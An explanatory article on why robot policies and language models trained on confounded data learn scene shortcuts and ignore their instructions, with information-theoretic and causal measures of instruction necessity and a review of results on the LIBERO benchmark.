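# Designing training data so that instructions, and not the surroundings, determine what an AI system does

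## How a trained system can come to ignore its instructions

Many robots and nearly all AI assistants act on instructions in ordinary language. Engineers usually build this ability by training a neural network on examples, each of which pairs a situation and an instruction with the right response. The network can learn to reproduce every response without using the instruction if something else in its input predicts the response. For example, if the training examples show only one job per room, a robot may do that job whenever it is in that room, whatever anyone tells it. Preventing this means choosing the examples so that nobody could predict the right behaviour without reading the instruction.

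### Predicting what the demonstrator did

In imitation learning, a person performs a task, usually by steering a robot remotely, while a computer records the camera images and the robot's movements. Each recording is paired with an instruction, such as "open the drawer". The network is trained to predict the person's next movement from the current image and the instruction. The resulting mapping from observations and instructions to actions is the robot's policy. Here, "scene" means everything in the policy's input except the instruction. For a robot, the scene is mainly the camera images.

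Let s stand for the scene, l for the instruction and a for the demonstrated action. The policy π gives each possible action a probability π(a | s, l), and training adjusts the network's parameters, a little at a time, to lower a quantity called the loss:

loss = −Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ, lᵢ)

The sum runs over all recorded moments i. A moment adds nothing to the loss if the policy gave the demonstrated action probability 1, and it adds more the lower that probability was. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on robots that navigate by verbal directions, gives its training objective in this form. Many newer robot policies are trained with a different measure of the gap between predicted and demonstrated movement, but the only aim of training is still to close that gap.

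The leading policies of this kind are vision-language-action models (VLAs). A developer starts with a vision-language model, a network that has learned from web images and text to answer questions about pictures, and continues training it on robot demonstrations until it outputs movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces VLAs from the first, RT-2 in 2023, to commercial systems that clean homes absent from their training data. Its notation groups the camera images, the instruction and the readings from the robot's joints into a single observation. This fairly reflects how the networks work, since the instruction is just another part of the input and nothing marks it as the part that should determine what the robot does. The review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) defines a VLA as having instructions as a "required" input, but a model can require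 an input and still produce the same output whatever that input contains.

Language models learn to follow instructions in much the same way. Pretraining on large amounts of text produces a model that continues whatever text it receives. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on prompts paired with good responses. When the prompts are instructions, this is called instruction tuning, which *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes as central to usable conversational systems. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own outputs, often follows. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the fine-tuning loss as −Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ), where yᵢ is the response and xᵢ the whole prompt. This loss has the same form as the robot's. A prompt often contains both a request ("summarise this") and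 a text to work on, which corresponds to the robot's scene, and the formula includes both in x without distinguishing them.

### Two kitchens

Suppose an engineer wants a household robot to carry out two requests, "open the drawer" and "wash the cup". She has two kitchens, one blue and one white. Each has a drawer, a sink and a dirty cup, so either request makes sense in either room. To save time resetting the furniture, she records all the drawer demonstrations in the blue kitchen and all the cup demonstrations in the white one. She labels every recording with the correct instruction.

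The trained policy predicts without error the movements in some recordings that the engineer set aside before training. In the blue kitchen, the robot opens the drawer when she asks it to, and in the white kitchen it washes the cup when asked. But when she goes back to the blue kitchen and asks it to wash the cup, it opens the drawer.

A system can learn to ignore its instructions even when training works correctly. The recordings contain only two of the four combinations of kitchen and request: opening the drawer in the blue kitchen and washing the cup in the white one. The rule "do what the instruction says" fits both, and so does the rule "open the drawer in the blue kitchen and wash the cup in the white one". Each rule gives every demonstrated action probability 1, so each has a loss of exactly zero. Other rules fit too, such as "wash the cup if the kitchen is white and the request is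 to wash the cup, and otherwise open the drawer". These rules differ only on the combinations that nobody recorded, so ten thousand more recordings of the same two combinations would leave the loss of every rule at zero.

The kitchen and the request are confounded in this dataset, meaning that they vary together, so nobody can separate their effects on behaviour. The problem is in the training distribution, which is how often scenes, instructions and actions occur together in the training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) connects such associations to what statisticians call a lack of positivity, which roughly means that some combinations needed to separate two explanations have no chance of occurring.

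The kitchen rule is a shortcut, a learned rule that fits the training data by using a cue that should not determine the behaviour. The term comes from work on image recognition. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network easily sorted new pictures with the same layout, but it did no better than chance once the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned to use position. Geirhos and colleagues point out that no network could have inferred from those pictures that shape was the intended cue. Similarly, nothing in the kitchen recordings shows that the engineer wanted the request to decide what the robot does. They would look the same if she had wanted a robot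 that handled drawers in blue kitchens and cups in white ones.

A physical robot has done almost exactly what the robot in the story does. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language-action model (VLA) on two instructions, each filmed from a different camera position. When they gave the robot the second instruction with the camera in the first position, it carried out the first instruction.

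The engineer is not unusually careless. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most robot datasets are made by having an operator repeat one task many times in a fixed scene, so a cabinet in view almost always means "open the cabinet". Some of the link between scene and instruction comes from the world, and more careful planning would not remove it. For example, Glossop and colleagues note that people may ask a robot to go to a doorway only when one is in sight. Collecting more data of the same kind does not help much with either problem, and Geirhos and colleagues found shortcut opportunities in very large datasets too.

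Suppose a language model is fine-tuned on data in which every contract comes with a request for a summary and every customer complaint with a request for a reply. The model could fit this data by summarising contracts and answering complaints, without using the requests. An employee who then asks for a summary of a complaint might instead get an apology addressed to the customer.

### Why the scene tends to win

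If several rules have the same loss, something other than the loss has to settle which one the network learns. D'Amour and colleagues argue that the choice is in effect arbitrary, and they show that changing only the random seed of a training run can change how the finished model behaves outside its training conditions. Glossop and colleagues go further and write that a model will ignore instructions it does not need for predicting the action. That seems too strong as a general statement, since a policy pays no penalty for using the instruction either. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained several VLAs on the same confounded demonstrations and then gave them instructions that conflicted with the visual cue. Depending on the model, the robot went for the cue's task in anywhere from none to all of the trials. (The model that never did so still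 completed the requested task only 10 percent of the time, so avoiding the shortcut was not the same as following the instruction.)

There is still reason to expect a network to rely on the scene rather than the instruction more often than not. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the right answer, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of either shape indicated the right category 90 percent of the time. A standard image network relied more on whichever shape was bigger. When one shape was four times as available as the other, the network kept relying on it even after the researchers made its colour the less reliable guide. In related tests on artificial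 data, deeper networks showed a stronger bias. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rises as it becomes more closely correlated with the right answer. Pairing each kitchen with a single request would therefore make the kitchen both a perfect predictor of the right action and a more available cue.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, note that an instruction to a VLA typically takes up a few dozen tokens, the units in which these networks process their input, while the images take up hundreds or thousands. This imbalance does not prove that the images have more influence, and Fang and colleagues present it only as a risk. Xing and colleagues suggest a compatible explanation, that networks first learn the big differences in their training data. In the large public collection of robot recordings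 that they analysed, the images differ sharply from one contributing dataset to the next, while the instructions are similar, mostly variations on picking up, placing, opening and closing.

The order in which a network learns cues matters because the size of each adjustment during training depends on the error that remains. Suppose the colour of the walls and the instruction predict the right action equally well, but the network learns to use the colour first. Once it gives the right action a probability close to 1, there is hardly any error left, and so hardly any pressure to learn what the words mean.

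Mistakes in the labels can make the problem worse. If one recording in fifty carries the wrong instruction, while the kitchen always matches what the person did, the two rules no longer tie. The kitchen rule has the lower loss, so training favours it. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this kind of conflict, where the intended rule scores worse on the training data, from a tie. Fixing it requires correct labels as well as more varied combinations.

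A system can also learn a shortcut that uses the instruction. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that some VLAs respond to a changed request by reaching for the place where the requested object stood during training, even if someone has since moved it. In the kitchen, such a robot would reach for the cup when told to, but would close its gripper on empty air if the cup had been moved. It uses the instruction but not the cup's current position, and it needs both to behave well.

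### What the operator can see

Suppose the engineer sells her robot to a family with a blue kitchen. The family becomes the robot's operator, the party that deploys it and is entitled to instruct it. For months they ask it to open the drawer, and it always does. A robot that could not tell one request from another would have done the same, because the kitchen and the request always called for the same action, but the family would naturally conclude that their robot obeys them. Lian and colleagues call this an "illusion of instruction following".

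Ordinary testing does not reveal this problem, because developers usually test a trained network on examples set aside at random from the dataset, and those examples contain the same pairings. A network can even score better on them and perform worse in use. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from recordings in which the dashboard is visible. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the human driver brakes, so the network can predict braking perfectly from the light. On the road, it then fails to brake for a pedestrian because the light is off. The paper also reproduces results from an earlier driving simulation. A policy that received the car's recent path as an extra input predicted held-out human driving better than one without it (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better).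 When the policies drove the car, the one with the extra input averaged 6.49 collisions, against 3.38 for the other.

These results are older, but the gap remains. Kadam and Parsa list several recent VLAs that score at least 97 percent on LIBERO, the most widely reported robot benchmark. They also cite a modified version of LIBERO on which many models largely ignore the instruction.

The failure is serious for an operator because it appears when the instruction matters most. The robot gets routine requests right, since those are the ones a scene predicts best. It fails when someone wants something the scene does not suggest, such as leaving the drawer shut today because there is a loose knife in it, stopping halfway, or doing the other job first. Fang and colleagues describe the failure as a significant risk to both safety and usability, and ignoring requests like these can compromise both.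 The family in the blue kitchen would discover the problem on the first day they needed the robot to do something else, though the engineer could have found it before selling the robot by running a single trial with a request that differed from what the kitchen suggested.

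## What it means for an instruction to be causally necessary

By asking for the cup in the blue kitchen, the engineer could have learned that her robot ignores requests. She would still not have known whether her recordings gave the network any reason to use them. "The instruction matters" can mean at least three things:

- The training data make the instruction necessary: no policy can reach the lowest possible loss on them without reading it.
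- The trained policy uses the instruction: changing the instruction, and nothing else, changes the action.
- The policy uses the instruction correctly: the new action is the one the new instruction asks for.

An engineer can test the data by training a scene-only policy, which never receives the instruction, and scoring its predictions on recordings she left out of training. If it does as well as a policy that receives both the scene and the instruction, nothing in the data requires the instruction. Lian and colleagues also compared policies trained with and without the instruction, but judged them mainly by how often they completed tasks in simulation. To find out whether a trained policy uses the instruction, she can run it on the same image with two different instructions and compare the movements. Testing whether the policy follows the instruction correctly takes longer, because the robot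 has to finish the task. In *ReSteer*, Chen, Tian and colleagues start a simulated robot on one task, change only the instruction partway through, and count how often the robot completes the new task.

Passing one of these tests does not guarantee passing another. A badly trained network can ignore an instruction even when the training data makes it necessary. A network can also use an instruction that its training data made redundant, if it learned what the words meant during pretraining. A robot that washes the cup whenever it is asked to open the drawer, and opens the drawer whenever it is asked to wash the cup, always uses its instructions but never carries them out correctly. Chen and colleagues describe less extreme versions of this last problem, in which different instructions push the policy towards different but equally wrong movements, or an instruction makes the policy settle confidently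 on one wrong movement.

### Measuring necessity in bits

Information theory gives an exact measure of how far the data make the instruction necessary. The entropy of a variable X is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where the sum runs over the values X can take. It measures how unpredictable X is, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. Write S, L and A for the scene, the instruction and the action. H(A|S) is the entropy of the action within a single scene, averaged over all scenes according to how often they occur. H(A|S,L) is the same average when the instruction is known as well. The difference is the conditional mutual information:

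I(A;L|S) = H(A|S) − H(A|S,L)

This is how many bits the instruction adds about the action for someone who can already see the scene.

I(A;L|S) is also the gap between the lowest imitation-learning loss a policy can reach from the scene alone and the lowest it can reach by also reading the instruction. The loss here is averaged over moments, with logarithms to base 2. For a scene-only policy, it equals H(A|S) plus a penalty for any mismatch between the policy's probabilities and the true frequencies. The penalty is never negative, so the loss can't fall below H(A|S). By the same argument, the lowest loss for a policy that also reads the instruction is H(A|S,L). The data make the instruction necessary exactly when the gap is above zero. If a policy's loss on fresh recordings from the same source is below H(A|S), the policy must be using the instruction at least some of the time.

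A scene-only policy has to be tested on held-out recordings, because the definition concerns the distribution that the recordings came from. No two camera frames are identical, so a large enough network could memorise the movement that followed each training frame and reach a very low training loss on any dataset without using the instructions.

Suppose the engineer has 100 demonstrations and treats each as a single choice between two actions, opening the drawer and washing the cup. Each action has its own request, so H(A|S,L) is zero and I(A;L|S) equals H(A|S).

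| Blue kitchen: drawer, cup | White kitchen: drawer, cup | Bits the instruction adds | Error of the best scene-only policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 0 | 0, 50 | 0 | 0% |
| 45, 5 | 5, 45 | 0.47 | 10% |
| 25, 25 | 25, 25 | 1 | 50% |

In the middle row, someone who knows only that the kitchen is blue should guess the drawer, and will be wrong 5 times out of 50. The entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. Ten demonstrations of the less common combinations therefore give almost half the entropy that full balance would.

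In all three datasets the instruction predicts the action perfectly, and I(A;L), which leaves out the scene, is 1 bit in every row. An engineer who checked only that the labels match the movements would therefore find nothing wrong with the first dataset. Leaving out the scene can also hide an instruction's influence. Suppose a robot has to open either a red or a green drawer, and the red one is on the left in half of the scenes and on the right in the rest. If every combination of instruction and layout is equally common, each instruction leads to a reach to the left half the time. I(A;L) is then zero, although within each scene the instruction completely determines the movement. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) uses an example with this structure to show that an average effect can miss a real influence.

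### Why a predictable instruction teaches nothing

The uncertainty about the instruction and the action together is the same whichever of them comes to light first:

H(L|S) + H(A|S,L) = H(A|S) + H(L|A,S)

Rearranging gives a second expression for the conditional mutual information, and with it the bound that Lian and colleagues use:

I(A;L|S) = H(L|S) − H(L|A,S) ≤ H(L|S)

The inequality holds because H(L|A,S), the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing both the scene and the action, cannot be negative.

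H(L|S) measures how unsure someone would be about the instruction after seeing the scene. In the first of the engineer's datasets, anyone who sees a blue kitchen knows that the request will be to open the drawer, so hearing the request adds no information. Lian and colleagues call this "Information Collapse", and write that in theory it prevents a model from learning any dependence on the instruction beyond what the scene already captures. Their claim is slightly too strong, because training on such data neither rewards nor penalises using the instruction.

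The bound is only a ceiling. An engineer could record many different requests in each kitchen and still have I(A;L|S) = 0, if they all led to the same movement. Glossop and colleagues make this point about navigation: a variety of instructions and environments is not enough, because different instructions also have to lead to different actions when the robot sees much the same thing. They derive a floor to go with the ceiling. Let C be the simple command that a movement carries out, such as "turn left", which they compute from the movement itself. Then

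I(A;L|S) ≥ H(C|S) − H(C|L,S)

The right-hand side is large when the robot does many different things from the same scene and each full instruction makes clear which one to do.

### From prediction to causation

Everything so far has been about prediction, but "causally necessary" is a claim about what would have happened if the instruction had been different. Courts usually test for causation in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains that a court asks whether the victim would have been harmed "but for the defendant's action". In the blue kitchen, the robot from the first dataset would have opened the drawer whatever the engineer had asked for, so by this test her request was not a but-for cause.

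Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, turn the legal question into a probability. For a cause X and an outcome Y, they write Yₓ for the value Y would have if someone overrode whatever normally determines X and set it to x. Overriding a variable in this way is an intervention, which Judea Pearl's notation writes as do(X = x). The probability of necessity is then

PN = P(Y would have been false without X, given that X and Y were both true)

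For the blue-kitchen robot this is 0. Tian and Pearl also define the probability of sufficiency, which is the probability that X would have brought Y about in cases where neither happened. A third quantity is the probability that Y would happen if X did and would not happen if X didn't. It comes closest to what an operator wants, which is for the drawer to open if she asks for that and stay shut if she asks for something else.

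Tian and Pearl point out that frequencies alone do not determine any of these three probabilities, even when there is no confounding. A patient either took the drug or did not, and nobody observes what would have happened otherwise. A trained policy is much easier to study, because an engineer can run it twice on the same image with the same random seed, changing only the instruction, and see both outcomes.

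She cannot do this with her recordings. The person whose movements they contain was following the instructions, and she would have washed the cup in the blue kitchen if anyone had asked. The request was therefore a but-for cause of what she did, and yet I(A;L|S) is 0 in the first dataset. Janzing and colleagues explain where the missing influence went. They think of a cause as a signal travelling along a wire. To measure its strength, they imagine cutting the wire and feeding the loose end with random values, drawn with the cause's usual frequencies. The strength is how far this changes the system's behaviour, in bits. In the notation used here, they prove that

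causal strength = I(A;L|S) + D

where D is never negative and is zero when the instruction and the scene are independent. For the demonstrator in the kitchens, the causal strength is 1 bit in all three datasets, since a random request would send her to the wrong job half the time. I(A;L|S) picks up 0, 0.47 and 1 bit of it. Only in the balanced dataset does the statistical quantity equal the causal one.

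Calculating the causal strength for the first dataset requires knowing what the demonstrator would have done with combinations that never came up. Janzing and colleagues assume this knowledge, and note that even someone who knows which variables cause which cannot get it from observational data. The engineer has it because she knows what the words mean, but a network trained only on her recordings lacks it.

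The match also requires that no hidden common cause, meaning something outside the recorded scene, influences both the instruction and the action. Suppose the robot has two arms. A left-handed operator records all the cup requests, in both kitchens, and a right-handed colleague records all the drawer requests. The instruction now predicts which arm the robot should use, even though the left-handed operator would still have used her left hand if given a drawer request. I(A;L|S) includes this information, and the network will learn it. The instruction is therefore necessary in the predictive sense, but part of what the policy learns from the words is the operator's handedness, which is unrelated to what they ask for.

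A hidden common cause can even reverse the apparent direction of an effect. In an example with invented figures, Tian and Pearl describe a drug that seems to save lives: among people who chose to take it, 2 in 1,000 died, against 28 in 1,000 of those who did not. When researchers assigned the drug, 16 in 1,000 died with it and 14 in 1,000 without it. The results differed because terminally ill patients avoided the drug when they had a choice. Observed frequencies match the results of intervening only when P(Yₓ) = P(Y|x), which is called exogeneity, or "no confounding". An engineer can meet this condition by choosing each request at random after the scene and the operator are in place. The same applies when she tests the finished robot. The family's months of successful drawer requests don't count as a test, because the kitchen influenced what they asked for.

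### When the scene and the instruction are each enough

The but-for test is known to fail when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the outcome, which philosophers call overdetermination. Suppose an arsonist drops a match in a dry forest just as lightning strikes, and either alone would have burned the forest down. Neither passes the test, because the forest would have burned without the match and also without the lightning. If the fire had needed both, each would pass, as *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) notes.

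There are several ways to repair the test. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) counts both the match and the lightning as causes, because the fire would have depended on either one if the other had been absent. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) treats only the pair as a cause and gives each member half of the responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts hold two people liable when each did enough to cause the harm. For a time, the American Law Institute recommended that courts ask instead whether an act was a "substantial factor", a test the encyclopedia calls circular and vague.

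The first kitchen dataset overdetermines the action in this way, since the kitchen and the request are each enough to predict it. A policy trained on it might learn to wash the cup only when the kitchen is white and the request is for the cup, and to open the drawer otherwise. If the engineer asks for the drawer in the white kitchen, the robot will open it and appear to follow the instruction. If she asks for the cup in the blue kitchen, the robot will still open the drawer. She needs to test both combinations missing from the dataset, because the first test alone would not reveal the problem.

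Under the definition in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, a drawer request in the blue kitchen should count as a cause of what this robot does, because the request would have made a difference in a white kitchen. That definition is sensible for assigning blame, since an arsonist should not be excused because of a coincidental storm. But it is the wrong standard for an operator. A family that wants a cup washed needs the request to make the difference in the kitchen they have. The plain but-for test, with the scene held fixed, is therefore the right one for instructions, despite its problems in law.

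### Shared movements, fixed instructions and paraphrases

Washing a cup and putting it on a shelf both begin with reaching for the cup. The right movement during the reach is the same for both goals, so the instruction adds nothing at that moment, even if the data and the policy have no fault. Chen and colleagues use I(A;L|S = s), the mutual information between action and instruction at a single state s, to find moments when a policy is not responding to language. They prove that the robot cannot be redirected from s if this value is below ε²/2. The proof assumes that a successful change of task requires the instruction to shift the policy's action probabilities right away by at least ε, measured as the largest difference in the probability of any set of actions. This assumption fails during a shared reach, because the robot could keep reaching for the cup exactly as before and then do whichever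 job it had been told to do.

A different problem appears later in a task. Once the robot is holding the cup under the tap, the image alone shows which job it is doing. For a policy that can tell what has happened so far, the information that the instruction adds over a whole recording cannot exceed H(L|S₀), the uncertainty about the instruction L given the opening scene S₀. With two equally likely requests, that limit is 1 bit however long the recording lasts, and the instruction adds nothing more once the movements have revealed the goal. In a recording of 500 frames, a handful might carry all of that information. Chen and colleagues similarly observe that when people record each task separately, language is informative for only a small part of each recording.

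Chen and colleagues tested three vision-language-action models on a benchmark where ten tasks share one scene, so a model cannot tell the goal from the opening image. All three completed more than 90 percent of the tasks when they started from the beginning. When the researchers changed the instruction partway through, the models completed the new task only 25, 30 and 40 percent of the time. Some of that drop may come from having to start a task in an unfamiliar position rather than from ignoring the words. Still, the results show that data can make the instruction necessary at the start of a task without producing a robot that people can redirect later.

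The definition is harder to apply to an instruction that never varies. Suppose every request in the dataset begins with "moving slowly", because the engineer never recorded fast movements. The phrase has zero entropy, so it adds zero bits, even if the demonstrator would have moved faster without it. Janzing and colleagues distinguish the influence a cause has at its observed frequencies, which mutual information measures, from the influence it could have. Channel capacity, the largest mutual information that any choice of input frequencies would produce, can measure the second. *Conditional Dependence via Shannon Capacity* (2016) also considers the simpler option of replacing the observed frequencies with equal ones. An engineer can estimate either quantity for a finished policy, because she can give it any instruction. Janzing and colleagues prefer ordinary mutual information, partly because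 the effects of rare inputs are hard to estimate from sparse data. The choice makes little difference for training, because the network can learn what "moving slowly" does only from recordings that leave the phrase out and show faster movements.

With paraphrases, the wording changes and the action should not. "Open the drawer" and "pull the drawer open" express one goal, so a policy that moves differently for the two is using its instructions in the wrong way. If G is the goal that an instruction expresses, the conditional mutual information splits into two parts:

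I(A;L|S) = I(A;G|S) + I(A;L|S,G)

The first part is the information the goal adds about the action, and the second is what the choice of words adds once the goal is known. In a good dataset, all of the information is in the first part. The ceiling H(L|S) does not separate the two. If the engineer asked only for the drawer, in ten equally common wordings, H(L|S) would be log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, but the instruction would add no information about the action. Counting the distinct instructions in each scene would make this dataset look excellent, so she should count distinct goals instead. To test the finished policy, she needs pairs of instructions that differ in goal, which should change what the robot does, and pairs that differ only in wording, which should not.

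## Scenes that reveal the goal

The engineer's first dataset had one request per kitchen. Lian and colleagues reported that most real robot datasets similarly confound the scene with the goal, because an operator repeats one task in a fixed scene.

Simulated data can have the same problem for a different reason. The LIBERO robot benchmark generates each task by starting with an instruction and then choosing a scene to suit it. An instruction about a cabinet drawer, for example, gets a kitchen with a cabinet. Unless the designers deliberately reuse a scene, each goal has its own scene.

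### The four LIBERO suites

*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced 130 simulated tasks for a robot arm to study how a robot that learns tasks one after another carries knowledge from one to the next. Each task has an instruction and 50 human demonstrations. Most work on VLAs uses 40 of these tasks, in four suites of ten, and tests policies on the same tasks they were trained on.

| Suite | What the ten tasks share | What differs between them |
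|---|---|---|
| Spatial | The job: put a bowl on a plate | Where the right bowl stands (a second, identical bowl is also in view) |
| Object | The job: put an object in a basket | Which object, and which other objects surround it |
| Goal | The scene: the same objects in the same places | What to do with them |
| Long | Several steps per task | Scenes and jobs |

Liu and colleagues designed the first three suites to separate knowledge about space, objects and goals, not to test whether a robot uses its instructions. But the suites also provide a natural experiment on that question, because LIBERO-Goal is the only one in which several tasks share one scene. In Goal, the opening scene is compatible with ten equally common tasks, so the instruction can add up to log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, of information. In the other suites, the layout usually identifies the task, so the instruction can add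 almost nothing. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) divides the suites in the same way.

In the original LIBERO paper, Liu and colleagues replaced the instructions for LIBERO-Long with labels such as "Task 5" and found no statistically significant difference in how well the robot learned. They concluded that the encoded instructions served only to distinguish the tasks. If the scene already reveals the task, a policy may not need even the label.

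### Training without the instruction

Lian and colleagues trained and tested a VLA on all four suites with the instructions hidden. They did the same on RoboCasa, a benchmark of simulated kitchen tasks. The table compares the results with those of the same kind of model trained normally.

| Benchmark | Success with instructions | Success without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
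| LIBERO-Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO-Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |
| RoboCasa (24 tasks) | 47.8% | 44.6% |

The scene-only policy's score on Goal is about what we would expect, since a policy that cannot tell ten equally common tasks apart will do the right one at most a tenth of the time. On the other three suites, it did almost as well as the full policy, or slightly better. It received no instructions, yet its average over all four suites is about 71 percent, which might be mistaken for the respectable score of a robot that follows instructions imperfectly.

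On RoboCasa, hiding the instructions lowered the success rate by only 3.2 percentage points. Both policies failed more than half of their attempts, so most failures must have some other cause, such as poor grasping. A policy without the instructions could therefore outscore one that has them if it grasped objects slightly better.

These experiments only approximately test the first of the three claims about necessity, that the training data make the instruction necessary. Necessity is defined by comparing prediction losses, but Lian and colleagues compared task success. A robot can finish a task with movements unlike the demonstrator's, or predict nearly every movement well and still drop a cup. But this difference in measures can't plausibly explain a gap as large as the one between Goal and the other suites.

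Lian and colleagues compared losses on BridgeData V2 and Fractal, two large collections of real robot recordings with more varied scenes. The policy trained without instructions reached a loss of 0.13, against 0.08 for the full model. They call these comparable and conclude that even varied data contain visual shortcuts. This is weaker evidence than the LIBERO results. The loss without instructions is more than 60 percent higher, so the instruction seems to have helped a good deal. Both losses were measured on training data rather than held-out recordings, so memorisation may have lowered them.

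The scene-only policy almost never succeeded in SimplerEnv, a set of simulated scenes that look different from the recordings. The same architecture trained with instructions averaged a 55.2 percent success rate. Whatever visual cues the scene-only policy had learned, such as the lighting or the background, were of little use in the new setting.

### Removing the instruction after training

Fang and colleagues instead took policies already trained on LIBERO with instructions, and removed the instructions only at test time. They tested OpenVLA-OFT, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and Physical Intelligence's π0 and its successor π0.5.

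| Policy | Average with instructions | Average without | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 83.2% | 98.2% | 85.0% | 10.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 68.2% | 56.6% | 71.6% | 10.2% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 28.0% | 26.8% | 15.6% | 3.4% |

(The last four columns show success without instructions.)

This design tests the second claim, that the trained policy uses the instruction, and the results differ by model. OpenVLA-OFT lost almost no performance on Object. π0 failed most of the time on every suite, including the three where Lian and colleagues had shown that a policy can succeed without instructions. So π0 seems to rely on instructions even where its robot data made them redundant.

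A low score in this kind of test is hard to interpret, though. A policy that has always received an instruction may fail because an empty one is unfamiliar, rather than because it lacks the information an instruction would have given it. A high score is easier to interpret, because a policy that completes 98 percent of its tasks without instructions does not need them for those tasks.

Newer models show the same difference between suites. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, replaced each instruction with an unrelated random sentence. They tested π0.5, Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 and two world-action models, which learn to predict how the scene will change as well as how to move. The four models completed 4 to 12 percent of the original tasks on Goal, but still completed 37 to 87 percent on the other suites.

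### Asking for something else in a familiar scene

Testing the third claim, that the policy uses the instruction correctly, requires a request that conflicts with what the scene suggests. Fang and colleagues built a benchmark for this called LIBERO-CF (CF for "counterfactual"). It keeps LIBERO's scene layouts but asks the robot to do a different task that is possible there but that it rarely or never did there during fine-tuning. The 50 tasks involve objects that had been part of the background, alternative target objects, longer jobs with new targets, and objects absent from the fine-tuning data.

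In each trial, Fang and colleagues recorded whether the gripper touched the object named in the request and whether the robot completed the request, which they call faithful behaviour. They also recorded the same two things for the task the robot had learned in that scene, which they call biased behaviour.

| Policy | Touches the named object | Completes the request | Touches the training-task object | Completes the training task |
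|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |

All three policies complete more than 94 percent of the standard LIBERO tasks. The result for π0 shows why the second and third claims need separate tests. π0 failed without instructions, so it appeared to depend on them, but it carried out fewer than one in ten of these new instructions.

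The object a robot touches is a better guide than its success rate to whether it is following the instruction. A robot may reach for the right object and then fumble it because it has never practised that grasp, and this lowers the success rate as much as reaching for the wrong object. But lack of skill can't fully explain the failures, because π0.5 completed the old task, which nobody had asked for, in 60.9 percent of trials.

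Fang and colleagues also removed the training-task object from the scenes in one of the suites and kept the requests the same. Averaged over the three policies, contact with the named object rose from 39.0 to 64.4 percent, and success doubled from 20.0 to 40.0 percent. A robot that picked objects at random would also do a little better with one fewer wrong choice, but probably not twice as well. So in many of the original trials, the robot could have carried out the request if the familiar object had not been there.

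*Beyond Linear Decodability* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) supports this. It reports that OpenWAM, a world-action model, touched the named object in 14.4 percent of LIBERO-CF trials and completed the request in 5.1 percent. After extra training in locating the named object in the image, with no new demonstrations of movement, the model touched the object in 90.3 percent of trials and completed the request in 65.1 percent. It evidently already had most of the physical skill it needed.

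Jiang and colleagues controlled for skill in another way. In LIBERO-Object scenes, they changed only the requested object, choosing one that was visible, within reach and present in the training data. π0.5 went for the requested object in 13.0 percent of trials and for the original one in 86.5 percent. The other three models went for the requested object less than 2 percent of the time. Results were similar on real robots in six scenes, where π0.5 went for the requested object in 10.8 percent of trials and GR00T N1.7 in 4.2 percent. Yet simple classifiers could accurately identify the requested object from the models' internal activity, so information about the request was present in the networks even though it rarely determined which object the robot picked up.

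### How far the scenes explain the failure

In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) make the most direct comparison between suites. They trained a single OpenVLA-OFT policy on all four suites, then replaced each instruction with one for a different task possible in the same scene. The policy completed the new task 98 percent of the time on Goal and 0 percent of the time on Object. The same network produced both results, so a general inability to process language cannot explain the difference.

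Results for π0.5 are less consistent. When Xie and Alanwar swapped its instructions on Object, it completed the requested task 28 percent of the time, the scene's usual task 30 percent, and neither 42 percent. Jiang and colleagues found a much stronger preference for the original object. The two teams chose their replacement requests differently, which may explain some of the difference. In some of the "neither" cases, π0.5 may have reached for the place where the requested object used to be, an error that Zhang and colleagues describe.

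Chen, Hou and colleagues tested π0.5 in 381 runs with altered requests or scenes and labelled what it did. In 69 percent of the runs it followed a familiar behaviour. This was usually the original task, but in 15 percent of all runs it was another task from the training data. In those cases the new wording changed the robot's behaviour, though to the wrong routine, so the model does not simply ignore its instructions.

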